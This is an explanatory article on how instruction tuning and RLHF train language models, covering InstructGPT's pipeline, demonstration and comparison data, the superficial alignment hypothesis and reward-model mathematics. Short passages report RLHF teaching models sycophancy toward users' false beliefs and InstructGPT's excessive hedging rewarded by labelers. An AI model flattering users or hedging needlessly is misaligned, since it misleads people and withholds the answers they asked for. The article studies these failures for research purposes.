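# Instruction tuning and RLHF: how each aligns a language model with human intent and preference

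## What instruction tuning and RLHF are meant to do

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for further training a language model that has learned to predict text. They exist because a model can predict text very well and still not do what its user asks. Researchers call the work of fixing this problem alignment. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to requests. RLHF trains it to produce answers that people prefer, usually with the help of a second model that predicts those preferences. Developers normally apply both, instruction tuning first.

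### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

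$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call a model with only this training a base model.

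The pretraining objective does not distinguish questions from other text. A question on a web page may be followed by an answer or, on an exam sheet, by another question, and a base model assigns some probability to all such continuations. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples of failures from early work with GPT models. The prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. A request to translate "The small dog" into French produced an English sentence in which the small dog crosses the road. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports similar failures by GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced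 three more story prompts. Given a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options.

A model that fails in these ways may still be able to answer. GPT-3 answered the code question in about half of its attempts. Users of base models also learned to make an answer more likely by writing the prompt as a document that an answer would naturally continue, such as a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question and "A:". Two of InstructGPT's authors each spent an hour looking for a good prefix of this kind, and labelers clearly preferred GPT-3's outputs with the best prefix to those without one.

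Further training may only need to teach the model something fairly narrow, which *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) splits into two parts. First, the model should treat the prompt as an instruction to follow, not a pattern to continue, so that it doesn't respond to a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. Second, it should treat text that resembles the example answers as the desirable response.

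Base models vary in how much of this they still lack. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that all of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models readily work as chat models, even with no special formatting around the question. It hypothesizes that this is because Alibaba put question-and-answer pairs into the pretraining text of the mathematical versions. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, had already suspected something similar of earlier models, since many trivia pages on the web list questions with their answers. A base model may therefore have seen questions answered on request before any instruction tuning.

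### The usual order of training

InstructGPT set the pattern, in three steps.

1. People write answers to a set of prompts. A prompt together with its written answer is a demonstration. Training continues with next-token prediction, now on these answers, and yields the instruction-tuned model. Another name for this step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For InstructGPT it used about 13,000 prompts.
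2. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. Each judgment that one answer is better than another is a comparison. A reward model, which gives a prompt and an answer a single number, learns to predict these judgments. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts here and asked for rankings of four to nine answers at a time, so that one ranking without ties gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.
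3. The instruction-tuned model answers further prompts (31,000 of them), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. A KL penalty, which is a cost on the policy's statistical distance from a fixed reference model, discourages it from straying far from where it began. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned one.

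RLHF is the name for the second and third steps. Developers can repeat them, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers.

Instruction tuning comes before RLHF because people's comparisons become informative only once the model attempts answers. Comparing two continuations that both ignore the question reveals little about which answer is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used their supervised model to produce the first summaries for people to compare, and as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. Jurafsky and Martin describe the preference stage as a nudge to a model that already performs well. In 2025 they keep the same order but allow for other methods in the second stage, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

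Both stages take little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, roughly 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a thousand trillion operations per second.)

A model "trained with RLHF" has usually had instruction tuning as well, so the useful comparison is between instruction tuning alone and instruction tuning followed by RLHF.

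### Intent, preference and the data that stand in for them

Intent is what the user wants done. Ouyang and colleagues include both explicit intentions, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as getting a truthful answer that is neither biased nor harmful. For example, users seldom tell a model not to make things up, but they still want it not to. Preference is simpler. It is which of two answers a particular judge favours. The judge may not be the user, and the preference is relative to the two answers being compared.

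Neither kind of training data contains intent itself. A demonstration records one answer that one person thought fitting, but not which parts of the answer matter. Stiennon and colleagues point out that training on demonstrations does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of a different synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones.

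A comparison records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not whether the preferred answer is any good. Jurafsky and Martin adapt an example from a public preference dataset in which a user asks whether garlic, as a natural antibiotic, helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make the user stink. The rejected answer is that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics and so would probably help. The label doesn't indicate whether garlic helps with colds.

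### Three cases that separate them

Ouyang and colleagues list "start with where" as a complete prompt among their realistic examples of what OpenAI's customers submitted. A labeler writing a demonstration for this prompt cannot ask the user what it means, so the demonstration records the labeler's guess at the intent. Comparisons have the same problem, because labelers rank the answers by how well they fit their own guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this guess could differ from what the user meant. They asked labelers to infer the intent as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts.

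That figure probably understates the problem, because a prompt can look clear even when its purpose is unstated. A toxic paragraph is harmful in a customer chatbot, but it may be what a developer needs to train a toxicity filter. OpenAI's labelers saw the prompt without knowing how the output would be used. Switching from demonstrations to comparisons doesn't solve this, because labelers still lack that information about the user.

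Many people can tell which of two poems is better but could not write either. A model trained on poems written by such a person learns to imitate mediocre poems, but the person's comparisons of the model's own poems can steer it toward better ones than the person could write. A main reason to learn from comparisons, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), is that it suits tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. Jurafsky and Martin likewise note that preferences in general require an opinion about the result but no knowledge of how to achieve it.

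There is some evidence that training on comparisons has an advantage over training on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred summaries from models trained on comparisons to the human-written summaries used as demonstrations, although Reddit users had written those quickly for their own posts, not as professional writers. But labelers can only choose among the outputs they are shown, so the model must sometimes produce a good one by itself before anyone can reward it. The model will also learn the labelers' biases, such as a preference for poems with easy rhymes.

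In the last case, the user holds a false belief and prefers answers that agree with it. By the definition above, the user's intent includes getting the truth, which conflicts with this preference. If this user judges the comparison, the false answer wins, and RLHF can then train the model to flatter users, a tendency known as sycophancy. A demonstration would avoid this problem only if its writer knew the facts and was willing to contradict the user. The result therefore depends less on the format of the data than on who supplies it and what instructions they have.

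OpenAI told the labelers who produced its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but told those in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Under the evaluation guidelines, an output should refute a false premise, such as the one in a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. InstructGPT did not reliably do so. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories, some of them from experts, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained few false premises. The answer is therefore weak evidence about flattery, because the model could have given it even if no labeler had ever rewarded agreement with such a claim.

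A related failure, excessive hedging, is a better example of a misdirected preference. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began its answer by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that this happened partly because labelers were told to reward epistemic humility, so the reward model learned to reward hedging.

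Counting truthfulness among a user's unstated aims is reasonable, but it is partly a choice researchers make on the user's behalf, since a user may simply want agreement. Ouyang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets of alignment. They say they chose inferred intention for simplicity.

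### Whose preferences

The judges for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI selected them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

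These labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% (±1.5 points) of comparisons. A separate group, whose judgments OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed 77.3% (±1.3 points) of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task, and they are close to the 73% agreement among researchers in the summarisation project. But two people choosing at random would agree half the time. As a rough illustration, suppose each comparison has a common verdict, which each labeler independently reaches a fixed share of the time. Agreement of 72.6% would put that share at about 84%, so roughly one judgment in six would differ from the common verdict. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one labeler, so those judgments usually couldn't be identified from the training data.

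The held-out labelers had not taken the screening test, yet they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. OpenAI also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Training had therefore captured more than the quirks of a few individuals. But the held-out labelers came from the same vendors as the training labelers, and agreement within one pool of contractors is poor evidence about everyone else's preferences.

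Researchers and customers influenced the training data along with the contractors. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The close supervision of labelers was a response to a 2019 project, in which labelers had rated a model's outputs highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues then gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and got them to agree with researchers 77% of the time. Such supervision makes the data more consistent, but it also brings the labelers' recorded preferences closer to the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model to a specific group of people and not to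 "human values" at large.

### How the two methods came together

Learning from comparisons is older than instruction tuning, although it now comes second in training. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, were motivated by tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward. They ran their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. These choices trained a reward model, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the reward model's predictions. On the standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on one driving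 game but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

Stiennon and colleagues brought the approach to text in 2020, with summaries of Reddit posts. Summarisation suited them because it is hard to score without human judgment, and critics had said that the standard automatic measure, which counts overlap with a reference summary, tracked that judgment poorly. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries from human labelers and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Labelers preferred this model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

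Instruction tuning grew out of the question of whether a model could perform a task from a description alone, without worked examples in the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used the term for training a model on a collection of datasets phrased as instructions. Writing so many tasks from scratch would have been expensive, so they took 62 existing research datasets, covering tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering, and wrote ten templates for each to turn its entries into instructions with answers. They trained a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN. To check that it could follow instructions for kinds of task it hadn't practised during instruction tuning, they held out whole families of tasks. For example, a model tested on whether one sentence implies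 another had been tuned on no dataset of that type. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt.

Sanh and colleagues built a parallel collection and a model called T0 within weeks. They also covered 62 datasets in 12 tasks, but asked the research community to write the prompts. They encouraged the 36 contributors, from 24 institutions, to vary their style because they wanted a model that could handle different wordings of the same request.

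Both collections reflect researchers' preference for tasks with answers that a program can check. But labelers classed about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. No dataset holds the correct answer to a request to list five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. InstructGPT therefore took its prompts largely from customers, its demonstrations from hired writers and its last stage of training from the summarisation project. Labelers preferred the outputs of its smallest version to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times the size.

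## How instruction tuning learns from example answers

Each demonstration consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. Instruction tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the answer more probable given the prompt. Much of what the method can and cannot teach follows from the formula for this adjustment.

### The loss

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For one demonstration, the loss is the negative log-probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens, added up over the answer:

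$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the loss, and a token that it thought improbable adds a lot.

Suppose the prompt asks for an English translation of "Le film était superbe" and the demonstrated answer is "The film was superb". For simplicity, each word counts as one token. The model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1.

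| Answer token | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| film | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| was | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| superb | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Whole answer | 0.008 | 4.83 |

The last token, "superb", contributes nearly half of the total loss. Before the model assigns probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A training update raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so "superb", at 0.9, gets the largest increase, while the figure for "was" is only 0.2. The update lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If an update doubled the probability of "superb" to 0.2 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 4.14. In practice, other probabilities also change because the same parameters produce the scores for every prompt, so training on one translation can affect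 the next.

Pretraining uses the same loss, but the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, lists practical differences, such as smaller updates in instruction tuning. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and for the open model OLMo 2, its peak was thirty times lower in instruction tuning than in pretraining. Developers also put each demonstration into a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. The answer ends with an end token, which counts toward the loss like any other, so the model also learns when to stop.

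The sum runs over answer tokens only. The model reads the prompt, but developers usually leave its tokens out of the loss because they want the model to answer users, not predict what they will ask. If prompt tokens were included, 96% of the predictions counted for a 1,000-token article with a 40-token summary would be of the article's tokens. It is not settled whether leaving prompts out is better. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* cites work by Shi and colleagues (2024) in which training on the instruction and response together gave better results than training on the response alone. For conversations, developers can also choose to train on every assistant turn or only on the last one.

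### What the loss cannot express

A demonstration shows one good answer and no bad ones. In the translation example, the model gave 0.9 of its probability to words other than "superb". The last token adds 2.303 to the loss whether most of that 0.9 went to "great", which is a harmless rewording, or to "terrible", which reverses the meaning.

The update also does not account for how bad each alternative word would be. If "great" had a probability of 0.6 and "terrible" 0.01, training would push "great" down sixty times as hard because it was more probable. This is why Stiennon and colleagues complain that training does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) extends the complaint to fine-tuning on any dataset of desired responses.

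The loss also trains the model to copy the demonstrators' mistakes. Over a large dataset, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a tenth of the demonstrations that name Australia's capital give Sydney, the model with the lowest loss gives that answer a tenth of the time. More training on the same data brings the probabilities closer to those frequencies, so it cannot remove the mistake.

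### Training on someone else's text

During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding words, even when it would usually have written something else. For example, it predicts "was" after "The film", although it gave "film" a probability of only 0.2. In use, the model continues from its own words. If it gets a date wrong in the first sentence of an answer, it has to continue from a mistake that a careful demonstrator would not have made. Its training included few examples of recovering from such mistakes, so it may build on the error.

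Stiennon and colleagues list this shift among the reasons why imitation can fall short. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say more generally that training on outside text may fail to correct errors that arise only in text the model generates itself. Such errors have more chances to occur in long answers. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, only about 13% of 200-token answers would be free of mistakes. This is a rough estimate, because real errors aren't independent and some do no damage.

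Text from outside the model also has an advantage, because it can demonstrate behaviour that the model would almost never produce itself. RLHF would have to find that behaviour among the model's own answers.

### Where demonstrations come from

The model copies whatever the example answers contain, so where those answers come from matters a great deal. Converting academic datasets, as FLAN and T0 did, made examples easy to get, but only for the kinds of task that researchers already had datasets for.

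Human writers, such as OpenAI's contractors, can cover the requests that users actually make. The public dataset Dolly has 15,000 handwritten pairs, and No Robots, with around 10,000, was among the best available soon after ChatGPT came out. Web forums are a cheaper source of human writing. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 750 of their 1,000 demonstrations from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction. They had to edit some of this text to sound like an assistant, for instance by changing "This article" at the start of a wikiHow article to "The following answer". They wrote another 200 demonstrations themselves and took the last 50 from an academic collection.

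The third source is a stronger model. A language model generated both the instructions and the answers in Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 pairs. According to the RLHF Book, large synthetic datasets now work best for most tasks, and about a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point for later training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

The way example answers are written affects the tuned model. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) had a large Llama model rewrite the answers in three datasets to be clearer, better organised and friendlier. A GPT-4 judge then preferred models tuned on the rewritten answers to models tuned on the originals, except for one dataset, a version of Alpaca whose answers GPT-4 had already written. The judge may prefer prose that resembles its own, so the result is better evidence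 that tuned models take on the style of their data than that the style is good.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Instruction tuning could add behaviour that the model would practically never have produced, or it could shift probability among answers the model already had a reasonable chance of producing. Zhao and colleagues think it can do both, depending on the data. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which instruction tuning mostly shifts probability among existing answers. On this view, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users, so a small set of examples should be enough.

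Zhou and colleagues tested this by tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on only their 1,000 demonstrations, which had varied prompts but answers in a uniform style. Crowd workers tended to prefer the resulting model, LIMA, to the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA also did fairly well against models trained with RLHF. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 that were excellent. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 16 answers met the requirements.

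The paper's experiments on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, varied the training data. Removing the quality filters from 2,000 Stack Exchange examples lowered the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, although the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold, from the same filtered source, made no difference. In all three experiments, ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness, and a confident, well-organised answer can seem helpful even when it is wrong.

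The best evidence in LIMA comes from its test of conversation. The 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how to hold a conversation, so they may have only shown it that a conversation was wanted.

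LIMA also had weaknesses that this evidence doesn't cover. Zhou and colleagues say that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak answer. The training data included only 13 examples of full or partial refusals, and LIMA responded safely to just 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. Perplexity on held-out answers, the exponential of the average loss per token, was also a poor guide to progress. It got worse during training while the model's own answers improved, so the researchers chose the final version by hand.

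### Training on answers alone

If pretraining has already taught the model how answers relate to instructions, tuning should work even without the instructions. Two groups tested this independently in 2024 with a method called Response Tuning. They deleted the instruction from every demonstration and trained on the answers alone, so the model learned what answers look like without seeing the questions they belonged to.

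An and colleagues tested response tuning on four base models and three datasets, and had three students rate the answers to 805 instructions. Across models and datasets, the raters found acceptable 1% to 6% of answers from the untuned models, 81% to 97% from the response-tuned models, and 86% to 99% from models given ordinary instruction tuning. When the training answers included refusals that explained a safety rule, the response-tuned models also learned to refuse unsafe requests, though they had never seen such a request in tuning.

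*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* found a similar result with LIMA's data. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of head-to-head comparisons with an instruction-tuned version of itself before response tuning and 43.3% after, where 50% would mean equal quality. The paper's explanation is that base models can already match answers to instructions. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model still didn't reliably write an answer, because text that isn't an answer could be more probable than either answer.

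The same work then showed that a model can get better at following general instructions from example answers to a single narrow task. A Llama model tuned only to write poems from titles won 22.9% of its comparisons on general instructions, and one tuned only on school maths problems won 23.7%. An untuned model with three handwritten rules won 24.4%. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. But a model tuned on chess games won only 2.1%, no better than the base model.

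The pretraining text may already have contained instruction data, which could explain these results. To address this, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* repeated the experiment on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining text. Response tuning reached 43.7%.

Including the instructions in training still helps a model meet detailed requirements. An and colleagues measured the share of a prompt's requirements that each answer met. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.77 with instruction tuning and 0.69 with response tuning. One prompt required exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote sensible questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

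### Tasks that keep improving

Most of this evidence comes from general chat, where a suitable style is a large part of a good answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead studied tasks with checkable results: maths, code, multi-step reasoning, and instructions with verifiable requirements. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law, $D^{1/b}$, with $b$ fitted to each case. The power law must eventually break down because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but they saw no early plateau of the kind LIMA would suggest.

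They also compared two sets of 1,000 tuning examples on Llama-3 8B. The model solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after tuning on LIMA's data, and 46.5% after tuning on examples from GSM8K's own training set. A GPT-4o judge comparing the two models' answers preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-tuned model's 0.24% of the time. A judge can therefore strongly prefer the model that gets more maths problems wrong, which is a reason for caution about the ChatGPT grades in LIMA.

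To see what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more examples. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

The extra examples may not have taught the model any new mathematics. An and colleagues tested a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. The untuned model solved 55.7% of the problems, and the version tuned on LIMA solved 50.6%. The two projects used different models and test conditions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that much of the gap between 14.7% and 46.5% came from a failure to use an ability the base model already had, which could be brought out either by tuning on step-by-step maths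 demonstrations or by putting worked examples in the prompt.

Evidence from inside the models is similarly mixed. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral layer by layer. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the internal representations were nearly identical through the first 56 layers and diverged only near the output, which fits the idea of a change in style. But the layers that tuning changes most are not necessarily the most useful ones to train. When the researchers trained small sets of added weights in selected layers, using only the last fifth worked poorly for learning maths. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding weights only to an upper-middle fifth gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for the usual practice of adding them to all layers.

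### Measuring superficiality by program length

Part of this dispute is about words, because nobody had said how to measure "knowledge" or "capabilities", so the same result could count for or against the hypothesis. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on a task, given access to the model's parameters $\theta$.

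$$C(\text{task}_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

In terms of program length, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. For example, a program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain a working knowledge of language as well as arithmetic. A program that can call a good pretrained model might need little more than a prompt.

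No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Each program's length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that scores at least as well. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained training examples and code to tune the model on them, and some contained a small set of extra weights. To save space, the programs stored their text compressed with the model itself, so predictable text took fewer bits. The number of bits needed for a token is roughly its negative log-probability in base 2, which is the training loss in different units. "The film was superb", with a loss of 4.83, would take about 7 bits.

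The experiments used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. That program is around 1/400,000 the size of the model, assuming 16 bits per parameter. The best scores on a test of instruction following required a little over 1.25 megabytes.

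These figures partly reconcile the two camps. The first 545 bytes produced most of the improvement, and the next 6 points took a program about 275 times as long. Even the largest programs hardly improved on 78.4%, so getting close to a perfect score may take far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that this explains Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a model can keep improving with more than a few fine-tuning examples. But "superficial" then becomes a matter of degree, because the definition requires a relatively short program and a relatively high score, and its proposers decline to set a cutoff.

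The measure also counts only the length of the finished program, not the data or computation used to find it. A compact set of extra weights may come from training on a full dataset, so the 151-kilobyte figure doesn't imply that 151 kilobytes of demonstrations would be enough.

The researchers also measured how the required program length changes over a model's training. For SmolLM3 after pretraining, performance on GSM8K levelled off only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score. After post-training, which for these models includes more than instruction tuning, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach good performance that pretraining had already made possible. Part of the effect may simply come from the post-training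 data, which for both models included the training sets for GSM8K and the instruction-following test.

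## How RLHF learns from comparisons between answers

A comparison shows which answer was preferred but doesn't give the language model an answer to copy. RLHF therefore first trains a reward model on many comparisons to predict which answers are preferred, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to a reward

For InstructGPT, most of the answers that labelers ranked came from instruction-tuned models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also built the reward model from an instruction-tuned model. They removed the final layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and trained the rest to output a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly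 because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

Nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. It learns the numbers from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

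When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, it has an 88% chance.

The loss for one comparison is the negative log-probability of the verdict that the labeler gave. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it is:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

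The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred answer one point below. In the second case, the update that raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's is almost three times as strong.

Suppose 73 out of 100 labelers prefer one answer to another. The loss over their choices is lowest when the reward model scores the preferred answer about 1 point higher. The size of this gap therefore reflects how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. A small improvement that everyone notices can produce a bigger gap than a major one that most labelers miss.

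The loss depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also ranks all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, whether or not labelers would agree.

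In a ranking of $K$ answers, each answer appears in $K-1$ comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, which also meant running the reward model only once per answer.

### The objective and its optimum

The next step holds the reward model fixed and trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

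$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

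This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

This follows from substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

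Imagine a prompt with only three possible answers. A is short and correct, B is long and equally correct, and C is evasive.

| Answer | Reference probability | Learned reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 0.6 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| B: long, correct | 0.3 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| C: evasive | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

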